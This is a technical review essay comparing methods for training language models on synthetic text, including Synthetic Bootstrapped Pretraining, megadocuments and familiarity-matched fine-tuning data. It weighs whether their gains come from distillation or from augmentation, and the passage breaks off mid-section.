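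Lee and colleagues conclude that the views work as data augmentation, not as distillation from a strong teacher. The evidence is good for differences among capable generators, although a correlation would be hard to detect within a range of 2 points. The generators they name have at least 12 billion parameters, so the comparison is weaker evidence about what a model could do with views it wrote itself. Lee and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. *Continually self-improving AI* takes a different approach, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which uses no instruction-tuned generator.

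## Pretraining with no outside teacher

In the same-model experiments on QuALITY, the generator knew no more than the student, but it could rewrite articles well only because Meta had already trained the model on trillions of tokens and taught it to follow instructions. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generator almost entirely on the documents that the student would also learn from. If a student improves by training on this generator's text, the gain can't come from facts that only the generator was trained on. Zitong Yang, the first author, also led the work on EntiGraph.

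Few researchers have tried pretraining without an outside teacher, because a generator has to be competent before its text is useful. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave their student models only 200 million tokens of web text. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator because models the size of their students can't reliably follow instructions, and a capable generator would have cost too much to train. In their early experiments on QuALITY, rephrasings by a 1-billion-parameter Llama did not help and sometimes did harm.

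Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining (SBP) needs no instructions because its generator works without a prompt, but it does need scale. Yang and colleagues warn that the generated text may not even be coherent if the model and corpus are too small.

### Learning to write one document from another

Ordinary pretraining looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the documents in a corpus $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible:

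$$\theta_0=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\log p_\theta(d)$$

Every document has its own term in this sum, so the objective treats the documents as unrelated. But a web corpus may contain both the paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a program that implements it. SBP tries to turn such relations into training text.

The first step is to find related documents. Yang and colleagues use an embedding model to compute an embedding $e(d)$ for each document, and keep pairs whose embeddings are similar enough:

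$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pairs}}=\{(d_1,d_2)\in\mathcal{D}\times\mathcal{D}:\ \langle e(d_1),e(d_2)\rangle>\alpha\}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.75 and searched only among each document's 200 nearest neighbours. They also threw out any pair in which a run of 13 tokens from the first document appears in the second, so that the generator would not learn to copy.

In the second step, the pretrained model continues training, now to predict the second document of each pair from the first:

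$$\theta_S=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{(d_1,d_2)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{pairs}}}\log p_\theta(d_2\mid d_1)$$

One document can have many partners, which encourages the generator to write varied text. In the third step, the researchers draw a seed document $d_1$ at random from the corpus, sample a new document $d_2$ from $p_{\theta_S}(\cdot\mid d_1)$, and repeat this until they have billions of tokens. They then pretrain a student from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

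Suppose the corpus contains the page about Ilse Maren and a local history page that gives 1971 as the year the Halsund bridge opened. With Maren's page as the seed, the generator might write a visitor's guide to the bridge. If the guide gives the correct year, the generator most likely learned it from the history page, which the student is also trained on. In a real example, the seed was a forum thread about coffee houses in San Diego. The generator wrote an essay on espresso machines in one attempt and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's in another.

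### Repeated text, synthetic text and fresh text

Yang and colleagues compared three students of the same design, each trained on the same number of tokens. In the smaller experiment, each student had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The repetition baseline trained on 10 billion unique tokens, repeated 20 times. The SBP student trained on the same 10 billion tokens 12.5 times, and its other 75 billion tokens came from synthetic documents, none of them repeated. The third student, which the researchers call the oracle, trained on 200 billion unique tokens from the same pool of web text.

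The larger experiment had 50 billion unique tokens and a training budget of 1 trillion. The 3-billion-parameter student trained on 125 billion synthetic tokens and a 6-billion-parameter one on 250 billion. The whole pool held only 482 billion tokens, so the oracle made about two passes over it. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests and perplexity on OpenWebText2, a separate collection of web pages.

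| Student and training budget | Measure | Repeated text | Change with SBP | Change with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 200 billion tokens | Accuracy | 47.66% | +2.32 | +5.54 |
| 3B, 200 billion tokens | Perplexity | 5.74 | −0.53 | −1.02 |
| 3B, 1 trillion tokens | Accuracy | 55.35% | +0.84 | +1.73 |
| 3B, 1 trillion tokens | Perplexity | 4.51 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 6B, 1 trillion tokens | Accuracy | 58.29% | +1.32 | +2.26 |
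| 6B, 1 trillion tokens | Perplexity | 4.25 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

SBP's accuracy gains were 42%, 49% and 58% of those from fresh text. Its gain in the smaller experiment was close to the 2.69 points from doubling the student's size and repeating the same 10 billion tokens. In that experiment, the SBP student started behind both of the others but kept improving after the repetition baseline levelled off.

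The perplexity results are much less impressive at the larger scale, where SBP lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's perplexity by less than 0.5%, a sixth of the reduction from fresh text. *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang's dissertation, calls perplexity the most basic measure of a language model's capability and makes improving it a goal, and by that standard the gain is small. The accuracy gain may still be real, because the paper cites earlier work showing that models with equal pretraining loss can differ on downstream tasks.

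It is hard to be sure, since Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Another of their comparisons gives a rough idea of the noise. To justify letting the oracle read its text twice, they trained one model on 400 billion unique tokens and another on 200 billion tokens repeated once. The averages differed by only 0.08 points because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. The model with repeated text was 5.2 points ahead on WebQS, which has short factual questions, and 3.2 points behind on ARC-Challenge, which has hard science questions. If differences like these are due to chance and independent of one another, the six-test averages of two equally good models would typically differ by about 1 point, which is roughly the size of the two gains at the larger scale.

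On the other hand, accuracy rose on all six tests in all three settings, which would be very unlikely if SBP did nothing. I am less sure of the size of the gains than of their existence, because the researchers chose the amount of synthetic text by comparing results on the same tests, which probably inflates SBP's scores a little.

WebQS also accounts for almost half of the 6-billion-parameter student's total gain. Without it, SBP's share of the oracle's improvement would be 45%, 45% and 49% in the three settings. The paper suggests that SBP may help larger models more, but that trend depends largely on one noisy test.

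The comparison with repetition has two other limits. First, it matches computation only for the students' training. The generator also needs a full pretraining run beforehand, so the whole procedure uses more than twice as much computation as the baseline. Second, all the students used the same training settings, even though a model trained on the same text 20 times may need stronger protection against overfitting. Kim and colleagues tuned both the number of passes and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, for their repetition baseline. Similar tuning might have narrowed SBP's lead.

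### Many of the synthetic documents contain errors

Yang and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 documents from each source for factual errors. It found errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment. In the larger one, it found them in 8.7% of documents from the 3-billion-parameter generator and 6.5% of documents from the 6-billion-parameter one. It found them in 1.8% of real web pages. In one synthetic article, Chelsea was about to sell the footballer Cesc Fàbregas to Arsenal, a transfer that never took place.

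About a third of all the documents made no checkable claims because they were diaries, opinions and the like. Among the rest, the error rate was 23% in the smaller experiment and 13% for the 3-billion-parameter generator in the larger one, compared with 2.6% for real pages. In the smaller experiment, 25.6% of the generator's documents were not relevant to their seeds, compared with 7.8% and 6.0% at the larger scale. The generator almost never copied a seed outright.

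A student that learns from this text is clearly not learning from a better-informed author. The gain was largest in the smaller experiment, where the generator made the most mistakes. But that student also had the least unique text, so it had the most to gain from any alternative to repetition. Yu and Xiong's results with faithful rewrites suggest that a more accurate generator would have helped more. If the extra accuracy came from a model trained on other data, the additional gain would be distillation.

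### Documents that share a concept

The paper's explanation starts from an idealized picture of how people write documents. A concept $c$, such as the transformer, comes first, and different authors then write different documents about it. Ordinary pretraining learns only how probable each document is overall:

$$P(d)=\int P(d\mid c)\,P(c)\,dc$$

To predict one document from another, a model has to work out what the first is about. If two documents on the same concept are otherwise independent, then

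$$P(d_2\mid d_1)=\int P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1)\,dc$$

The factor $P(c\mid d_1)$ is the posterior probability of each concept given the first document. Yang and colleagues argue that the generator learns this posterior implicitly, and that ordinary pretraining does not teach it.

The contrast is probably too sharp. Ordinary pretraining also gives a model plenty of practice at inferring the subject within a document, because it has to do this from the first half of a page to predict the second. The pairs add practice at doing this across documents.

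The direct evidence for the account is also weak. The researchers asked a language model to name the concept connecting each synthetic document to its seed, and report that the two always share one. But they told the model that the second document came from a concept abstracted from the first and asked it to guess the concept, and a model given that instruction will usually name one.

The same equations do suggest why the student gains, which the posterior alone does not explain, because the student never sees the seeds. Averaging over $N$ seed documents gives the distribution of the synthetic text:

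$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(d_2\mid d_1^{(i)})=\int P(d_2\mid c)\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(c\mid d_1^{(i)})\right]dc$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches $P(c)$ and the expression approaches $P(d_2)$, the distribution of real documents. A perfect generator would therefore produce fresh documents as good as the oracle's. The actual generator has only what it learned from its corpus, so it has to make up many of the details, and the errors show how often it gets them wrong. By the data processing inequality, it can only recombine what is in the corpus and cannot add facts on which the corpus has no bearing.

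Yang and colleagues argue that such combinations are needed because transformers often fail to infer "B is A" after training on "A is B". A student trained on one page about Maren and another about the bridge may never connect them, while a synthetic page that mentions both makes the connection explicit. They add that an architecture able to connect separate documents by itself would not need such pages.

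They also argue that SBP works differently from distillation because their best students trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text, whereas distillation studies typically find purely synthetic text more efficient. That argument isn't persuasive, because in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, rephrasings by an outside generator also worked best when mixed with web text.

### Why both descriptions of the method are right

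The dissertation says that the requirement of self-improvement "rules out distillation", but both the dissertation and the paper describe the mechanism as "a form of self-distillation", in which the generator becomes a more knowledgeable teacher and the final model its student. These statements use "distillation" in different senses. The requirement excludes knowledge from any stronger model trained on other data. It still allows the student to gain knowledge through text that another network wrote, which is what "self-distillation" means here.

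Kim and colleagues also read SBP in the second way, as distilling the generator into a model that trains on independent documents. This description is accurate because the generator is more capable when the student begins training. It has finished a full pretraining run and trained further on pairs, while the student starts from random parameters. The generator may well have learned relations that the student would miss however often it reread the corpus.

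Whether this is distillation as defined here depends on what counts as the source text. Any page in the corpus can serve as a seed, so the source text is the whole corpus. The student is trained on all of it, and apart from the help described below, all the generator's facts come from it too. Much of a synthetic document comes from the generator's memory rather than from its own seed page. For example, the forum thread about coffee houses did not contain the essay's material on espresso machines.

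Skills are less clear-cut, because the generator's extra training may have taught it to relate documents in ways that the student's own objective does not reward. Under a strict definition, that part of the gain could count as distillation. But the skill came from the shared corpus and a network no larger than the student, so a developer could get it without access to a more capable model.

### Outside help and missing comparisons

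The clearest exception is the embedding model. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which was trained on data outside their corpus, to find related documents. It wrote no text and only determined whether two documents were related, but it did this for 60 million documents with up to 200 neighbours each. It might link two pages that describe the same bridge under different names, a connection that a model trained only on the corpus might not make.

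The researchers acknowledge that an ideal version would take its embeddings from the pretrained model's own activations, as earlier studies did with models about a tenth the size. They say they used the Qwen model for speed, and they expect the choice to matter little because SBP needs only a coarse judgement of relevance. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

A language model also scored small samples of synthetic text for relevance and novelty before each large run, and the researchers used the scores to monitor the generator. The scores can have passed very little knowledge to the student, because they affected only a few choices about the procedure. The web pages came from DCLM, whose curators selected them partly with a trained classifier. All the students trained on pages from that selection, so the selection can't explain the differences between them.

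The experiment lacks a student trained on plain paraphrases. Yang and colleagues say their synthetic documents "go beyond mere paraphrases", and the examples support this, but they never tested whether going beyond paraphrase helps. Ordinary rewording by a generator trained on the same corpus might have produced much of the gain. Their base model could not reliably paraphrase on request, so this comparison would need a generator trained to paraphrase, perhaps on pairs of pages that report the same facts in different words.

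The SBP paper trained a second generator on random pairs of documents to check that SBP depends on real relations between documents. The average similarity between this generator's output and the seeds was 0.32, compared with 0.66 for the SBP generator. This confirms that training on related pairs keeps the generator on topic. The comparison doesn't show whether staying on topic helps the student, because no student was trained on the second generator's text.

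Another useful comparison would leave out the generator and place related documents side by side in the student's training text. Yang and colleagues discuss this method, which other researchers developed and called in-context pretraining, but note that a model's context length limits it. If it worked as well as SBP, SBP's gain would come from pairing related documents. One could also train a student on an instruction-tuned model's rewrites of the same 10 billion tokens. That student's lead over the SBP student would give a rough estimate of what an outside teacher adds.

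*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design, in which neither the generator nor the learner trains on natural data. The generator searches over programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Reinforcement learning rewards it for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. The learner trains on those sequences, and the researchers test whether its predictions of natural data improve as the two models train for longer. They present the method as an initial proof of concept. Any improvement could not come from a teacher trained on human text, but the design also has no source documents, so it cannot measure what rewriting contributes.

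## Held-out loss, larger students and ensembles

Unlike Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, the experiments by Kim and colleagues used an outside teacher. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the synthetic text for their students, and Meta had trained it on more than ten thousand times as much text as the students' 200 million tokens of web pages. Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that their gains are "not purely artifacts of distillation". They support this with a stricter measure of success than benchmark accuracy and with two experiments, one using a larger student and one combining the predictions of many students.

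### Scoring students on ordinary web pages

Held-out loss measures the student's prediction error on unseen web pages from the same collection as its source text. Practice with a benchmark's format doesn't improve it, because raw web pages look nothing like a generator's output. They have menus, slang and broken sentences, and a student that has learned to predict tidy prose will give them too little probability. If training on rewrites still lowers the loss on such pages, the student must have learned enough about language or the world from them to outweigh the mismatch in style.

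A good teacher can also lower a student's held-out loss, though this seems harder than lowering its loss on other kinds of text. Held-out loss is therefore a demanding test for a distilled student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained students to match a teacher's next-token probabilities during pretraining, which is distillation in Hinton's sense. They paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. The largest improvement in perplexity was 4.3% on held-out text from the training collection, and 8.9% on average over 11 other kinds of text. One teacher less than half the student's size made perplexity 0.3% worse on the held-out text and 1.6% better elsewhere.

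The student hasn't seen the held-out pages, but Llama probably trained on many of them, since they come from public web crawls. If Llama trained on a page about the Halsund bridge, it could add the bridge's opening date to a rewrite of the Maren page, and a student trained on that rewrite would then predict the bridge page better. Held-out loss rules out practice with the test's format as the explanation for a gain, but it doesn't rule out knowledge passed on from Llama.

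### Thirty-two rephrases of every page

The 200 million tokens came from 164,000 pages averaging 1,243 tokens. Llama rewrote each page up to 32 times as a Wikipedia-style article averaging 708 tokens, which makes about 3.7 billion tokens of synthetic text. The students had 300 million parameters and trained on a mixture of two streams, one with the real pages and one with the rephrases plus a copy of each real page.

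For each number of rephrases, Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of passes over the real pages and the share of training data that was synthetic. They stopped only when changing any one setting by a step made the loss worse. They tuned the repetition baseline the same way.

The baseline reached a loss of 3.55. The loss fell steadily as the number of rephrases grew and appeared to level off at 32 rephrases, where it was 3.41. This drop of 0.14 means 13% lower perplexity and is far too large to be chance, since similar models that differ only in their random seeds vary by about 0.01.

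To say what such a drop is worth, Kim and colleagues convert it into an amount of real text. The conversion comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, who found the best loss that a standard recipe could reach with 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a curve to the four results, with $D$ for the number of tokens in billions:

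$$L(D)=\frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}}+1.89$$

Solving for $D$ gives the amount of real text at which the standard recipe would reach a given loss:

$$D(L)=\left(\frac{1.30}{L-1.89}\right)^{1/0.23}$$

For the baseline's loss of 3.55, this is 345 million tokens. It exceeds the 200 million that the baseline actually had because the standard recipe uses much weaker weight decay and so makes poorer use of its text. For the rephrasing student's loss of 3.41, it is 507 million. The saving is the ratio of the two:

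$$\frac{D(3.41)}{D(3.55)}=\left(\frac{3.55-1.89}{3.41-1.89}\right)^{1/0.23}=\left(\frac{1.66}{1.52}\right)^{4.35}\approx 1.47$$

The published figure is 1.48, and rounding the losses to two decimals easily explains the difference. The constant 1.30 cancels out, so the result depends only on the exponent and the floor of 1.89. Both come from fitting a curve with three free constants to four data points, and the researchers who fitted it call such estimates noisy. But the result is not very sensitive to them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* fitted the same kind of curve to two better recipes and got exponents of up to 0.24 and floors of up to 1.96. Using 0.24 and 1.96 still gives 1.47.

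A 1.48-fold gain in data efficiency on 200 million tokens is equivalent to about 96 million extra tokens of real text. That is small compared with the 3.7 billion tokens generated by Llama, which was trained on much of the web. If the rephrases had added a lot of knowledge from Llama's training, the gain would probably be larger and keep growing past 32 rephrases. The plateau is consistent with Llama mostly restating the source page. This is only weak evidence, because Llama may add the same few facts each time it rephrases a page, and loss on raw web text may be a poor measure of knowledge learned from encyclopaedic prose.

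### Stitched rephrases and inserted rationales

Kim and colleagues found two ways to get more out of the same pages, both of which build a single long text, which they call a megadocument, around one real page. The first joins all the rephrases of a page end to end, followed by the page itself, instead of scattering them through the training data. The second cuts the page into equal pieces and has Llama write a short rationale at each cut, explaining how the text after the cut follows from the text before it. The table shows the results with 32 rephrases or rationales per page. The megadocument losses are calculated from the published savings using the formula above.

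| Training text | Held-out loss | Saving in real text | Gain in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pages only | 3.55 | – | – |
| Shuffled rephrases | 3.41 | 1.48-fold | 5% |
| Stitched rephrases | about 3.37 | 1.64-fold | 6% |
| Inserted rationales | about 3.34 | 1.80-fold | 9% |

The stitching result helps test for distillation because stitching changes only the order of the text. Llama wrote nothing more for the stitched student than for the shuffled one, so extra knowledge in the text cannot explain the difference between them. A stitched megadocument is about 24,000 tokens long. The student can attend to only 4,096 tokens at a time, but that is enough to see several versions of a page together.

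Putting the real page last worked better than putting it first. Kim and colleagues suspect that the student learns more from this order because the task is harder. A rephrase usually has less detail than its page, they reason, so predicting the page from the rephrase is harder than the reverse. They connect this with epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed.

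Most of the extra benefit of megadocuments at high numbers of rephrases seems to come from longer training. With megadocuments, students could train for five times as many steps before they began to overfit. When Kim and colleagues used the best settings for shuffled rephrases, megadocuments still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rephrases. A student that trains longer on Llama's text may also pick up more of whatever Llama added to it, so longer training could lead to some distillation.

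Distillation is a bigger concern with inserted rationales than with rephrasing, as Kim and colleagues say. The prompt asks Llama to include "any missing background knowledge" along with the reasoning behind each claim. If the Maren page jumps from her job at the road office to the Halsund bridge, a rationale might explain that the town had depended on a ferry until the bridge opened in 1971, and neither fact is on the page. The rationales averaged only 424 tokens, so the student trained on them reached the lowest loss with about 40% less generated text than the others. This could be because the rationales carried more outside knowledge per token or because they spelled out connections that the page leaves implicit, and no experiment in the study separates the two explanations.

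### A larger student

If the synthetic text helps only because Llama is more capable than the student, a more capable student should gain less from it. Kim and colleagues tested this by training students with 1.5 billion parameters on the same real pages and Llama text. The larger students gained more. For all three methods, the lead over a student trained on real pages alone grew by at least 0.06. With shuffled rephrases, it grew from 0.14 to at least 0.20.

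Kim and colleagues tuned the larger students less thoroughly and argue that the true increase is probably greater. This holds only if the larger baseline was already close to its best, since better tuning of the baseline would shrink the lead. It probably was, because the best settings that *Pre-training under infinite compute* found for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 8 passes and a weight decay of 3.2, were among those they tried. Tuning was more restricted for the larger students with synthetic text. None of them could make more than 8 passes over the real pages, although the small students did best with 16 or 32 when they had 32 rephrases or rationales per page.

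The trouble is that making the student five times larger hardly made it more capable. With so little text, the shortage of data holds a model back much more than its size does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the loss of a well-tuned model trained on 200 million tokens follows

$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The measured loss at 300 million parameters was 3.57. The formula gives 3.46 at 1.5 billion, and even an infinitely large model would get no lower than 3.43. Llama does not suffer from this shortage, so the larger student was still far weaker than its generator, and the experiment barely varied the capability gap that it was meant to test.

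A larger student may also be better at learning from a teacher. Lu and Liu trained students of four sizes with the same teacher, which had 8 billion parameters and had been trained on as much text as the students. Perplexity on held-out text improved by 2.8% for the student with 0.7 billion parameters, 3.9% at 1.7 billion, 2.8% at 3.8 billion and 0.8% at 8 billion, where student and teacher were the same size. The only difference from ordinary training was that the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, yet the gain grew by about 40% from the smallest student to the next.

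The sizes in that comparison are close to those in the megadocument study. Llama is 27 times as large as the small student and about 5 times as large as the larger one, while Lu and Liu's teacher is 11 times and 5 times as large as its two smallest students. Kim and colleagues' gain from rephrases also grew by about 40% or a little more. The match is probably a coincidence, since the methods are so different. Still, the comparison shows that a gain can grow with the student and be compatible with distillation over this range. A gain from distillation should shrink only as the student approaches its teacher, and Kim and colleagues had no student near Llama's level. They can point to better evidence from QuALITY, where larger students also gained more from rephrasing and a model improved by training on its own text.

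### Why a student can learn from a copy of itself

The second experiment builds on a case with no outside teacher. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and sampled 10 billion tokens from it without a prompt. It then trained a new model of the same design from scratch on both the real text and the samples. The first model's loss was as high as 3.71 because its settings suited a member of an ensemble better than a model used alone. The new model reached 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

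That is an improvement of 0.14, as large as the one from 32 Llama rephrases of every page, and all the information behind it came from the same 200 million tokens. When text is this scarce, a gain of that size is therefore not evidence that the student learned from an outside teacher. The real text was still essential, because with equal amounts of training, a student that saw only the samples ended at a loss of 4.07, worse than the model that wrote them.

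The researchers favour an explanation from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020). An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same data, usually with different random starting parameters, whose outputs are averaged to make a prediction. Ensembles are often more accurate than any of their members, even when the members are equally good. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to data that a model can classify using any of several features. For example, a model can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows. A network tends to learn one of these features, depending on its random starting parameters. Once that feature is enough to classify most of the training images, the network memorizes the exceptions instead of learning a second feature.

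Suppose each kind of object has two such features, and a share $\mu$ of the images show only one of them. A network that has learned one feature per object gets about half of those images wrong. An ensemble of $K$ networks fails only on images whose feature all $K$ of them missed, so its error rate is roughly

$$\text{error}_K\approx\frac{\mu}{2^K}$$

A network trained on another network's outputs learns the features favoured by its own initialization, and the other network's probabilities push it to learn that network's features too. It then has both sets, like an ensemble of two, and its error should fall from $\mu/2$ to about $\mu/4$. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a bound of $0.26\mu$ for a simple two-layer network. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, one common network design scored 71.7% when trained alone, 73.1% after self-distillation and 76.9% as an ensemble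 of ten.

The proof covers image classification and uses the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled text. It is an open question whether language models have alternative features in the same sense. But Kim and colleagues could test a prediction of the theory.

### Ensembles of students trained on rephrases

As an ensemble grows, its loss approaches a limit. In these experiments it closely follows

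$$L_K=L_\infty+\frac{a}{K}$$

where $a$ is a constant and $L_\infty$ is the estimated loss of an infinitely large ensemble. If self-distillation does no more than pack two models into one, an infinite ensemble has nothing to gain from it, because its members already cover every feature that random starts can find. Self-distilled members should reach a low loss sooner and then stop at the same limit.

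Kim and colleagues found this, with a limit of 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models and 3.32 for ensembles of self-distilled ones. For ensembles of students trained on synthetic text from Llama, the limit was at least 0.12 lower than for ordinary models, at 3.19 or below, with all three methods. So ensembling hardly reduced the gain from rephrasing, but it eliminated the equally large gain from self-distillation. These limits are extrapolated from a handful of ensemble members, but 0.12 is much larger than the likely error. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit of rephrasing is qualitatively different from that of self-distillation.

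Other results make the distinction between the two a little less clear. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text, saved 128 snapshots of it from two long training runs, and combined their predictions. Each snapshot after the first few also learned from the probabilities predicted by the one before it. This form of self-distillation lowered the ensemble's loss from 3.028 to 3.003, so it can improve an ensemble with a fixed training budget, but the improvement is about a fifth of what rephrasing achieved. It also doesn't contradict the result about limits, because Mandal and colleagues didn't estimate a limit, and snapshots from the same run differ less from each other than separately trained models do.

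Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiments suggest the opposite. They trained ten networks to imitate an ensemble and then combined those ten. On CIFAR-100, the new ensemble beat the original by at most 0.2 points for three of the six network designs, and did slightly worse or no better for the others. This supports the idea that such training mostly redistributes features the original ensemble already had.

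The ensemble test therefore rules out the two-model effect as the explanation for the gain from rephrasing, but it cannot rule out distillation from Llama. The limit for ordinary models reflects what models of this size can learn from the 200 million tokens, however many models one trains. Anything useful that those models could not get from the tokens alone will lower the limit, which might include Llama's varied wording or facts and skills that Llama acquired elsewhere. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the limits fall as the amount of real text grows, so another 200 million tokens of human writing would pass the same test, and so would knowledge that reached the student only through Llama.

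## Fine-tuning on answers from stronger models and from closer ones

In fine-tuning, the source text is often just a question, sometimes with a short answer, and the generator writes the reasoning. Distillation is then the obvious explanation for a gain, because the student learns from reasoning that isn't in the source.

Besides quality, answers differ in how probable they are under the student model before training. Suppose a question asks how old Ilse Maren was when she joined the road office. A human answer key might read "1962 − 1931 = 31". A language model would more likely write that she was born in 1931 and joined in 1962, so she was 31. The reasoning is the same, but a student that already writes in full sentences would have to change less to learn the model's version. If this familiarity matters enough, a generator that writes like the student could be more useful than a much stronger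 one that doesn't.

### Familiar wording

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) argued early on, in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, that a model learns better from answers that are familiar to it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B on up to 1,000 problems at a time, with answers from people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 41.3% before training, 43.4% after training on human answers and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. Even before training, both models assigned much higher probability to model-written answers than to human ones.

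GPT-4 is far stronger than Mistral, so this gap could be ordinary distillation. Many researchers attribute such gains to the extra detail in model-written answers, and Ren and colleagues tested that explanation. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, its answers became 57% longer and Mistral's score fell slightly, to 57.4%. When GPT-4 added steps to the human answers in the human style, the answers were longer still and Mistral scored 50.6%.

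They also had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers to get sets with the same content but different perplexity. Mistral scored 60.0% with the more familiar, lower-perplexity set and 54.7% with the less familiar one. On algebra problems, the scores were 30.3% and 23.1%. The comparison may not isolate familiarity, because paraphrasing can introduce errors as well as unfamiliar wording. When they repeated the experiment with Claude, the scores for the familiar set equalled those for Claude's direct answers in all six cases, so that set was probably the unparaphrased original.

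Another control used no stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human answers, using two of its own correct answers as style examples, and was trained on the rewrites that still reached the right result. This raised its GSM8K score to 51.0%, a gain over human answers almost half as large as the gain from GPT-4's answers, even though only 73.7% of the rewrites were kept. On the algebra and common-sense datasets, the gains over human answers were only 1 to 2 points, which could be chance.

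Finally, Ren and colleagues let the student model answer first and asked GPT-4 to correct its mistakes with as few changes as possible. Mistral trained on these corrected answers scored 56.2% on GSM8K and 31.4% on algebra. Training on GPT-4's own answers had given 30.2% on algebra. So GPT-4's full explanations added little beyond its corrections. But the corrections came from GPT-4, so what Mistral learned from them may be distillation.

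### Closer generators against stronger ones

*Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares familiarity and strength directly. Despite the method's name, the generator is a different model from the student. It receives a question with a reference answer and restates the answer in its own words. The researchers keep only the rewrites whose final answer matches the reference. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Two of the four generators were larger Qwen2.5 models, and the other two were newer and stronger.

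They measured familiarity by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a rewrite, which is the student's loss on the rewrite given the question, before any training. The published formula sums the loss over all tokens, but the published values only make sense as per-token averages. A value of 0.995 means that the student gave the tokens a typical probability of 37%, and 1.440 means 24%.

The table shows the average score of the three students, the NLL of the rewrites, and the share of rewrites that reached the right answer. The top row is for students trained on the reference answers themselves.

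| Generator | Chemistry score | NLL | Correct rewrites | Tool-use score | NLL | Correct rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | – | – | 54.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 0.995 | 99.0% | 55.7 | 0.650 | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.1 | 1.033 | 99.1% | 60.1 | 0.666 | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.1 | 1.440 | 90.3% | 50.5 | 0.873 | 95.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.8 | 1.245 | 99.8% | 56.0 | 0.812 | 99.3% |

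Students fine-tuned on answers from the two Qwen2.5 generators averaged 65.5 in chemistry and 57.9 in tool use, compared with 63.0 and 53.3 for students fine-tuned on answers from the stronger pair. Koh and colleagues conclude that familiarity predicts a student's score better than the generator's strength does.

The individual rows fit the pattern less well. In chemistry, Qwen3.5-27B wrote the least familiar text and still beat Qwen2.5-14B, 65.1 to 64.1. In tool use, Gemma narrowly beat Qwen2.5-7B, 56.0 to 55.7, and Qwen2.5-14B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 4.4 points even though its rewrites were slightly less familiar. Every tool-use score is a multiple of 1/97, so the test apparently has 97 questions, and the closer generators' 4.6-point lead amounts to four or five questions per student. Four generators are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the results do show that much stronger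 generators gave no reliable advantage. Students sometimes did worse with the stronger models' rewrites than with the original answers, as they did with Gemma's in chemistry.

The generators had little chance to contribute knowledge because they already had the reference answer. Koh and colleagues also trained students on answers that the two Qwen2.5 generators wrote without the reference answer. Calculated from the published differences, the chemistry scores were then 47.1 with the 7-billion-parameter generator and 53.0 with the 14-billion one, the reverse of their order when they had the reference answer. Over all the datasets tested, the two generators tied at 56.4 with the reference answer, and the larger one led by 2.8 points without it. So a generator's strength seems to matter more when it has to find the answer itself. Some of that lead may be due to filtering, because a weaker generator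 gets more answers wrong and so leaves fewer examples.

Familiar wording also explains only a small part of the total gain in chemistry. The students' average score rose from 28.9 to 63.5 after training on the reference answers, and the best rewrites added another 3.3 points. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the reference answers, so the large gain may include a good deal of distillation from GPT-4o, whichever model later reworded that reasoning.

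Familiar text may help partly because it does less damage to the model's other abilities. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size. Its scores on five tests of other abilities fell more when training moved it further from its original probabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.85. When they compared versions of a single dataset, the model improved more at mathematics after training on its own verified solutions than on those of DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoning model.

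### Unprompted text and a swap between models

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, used no questions or answers. They gave pretrained models only the marker that opens a document, let them write freely, and fine-tuned models on about 5 million tokens of the output. For comparison, they trained on the same amount of real text from Common Corpus, a multilingual collection.

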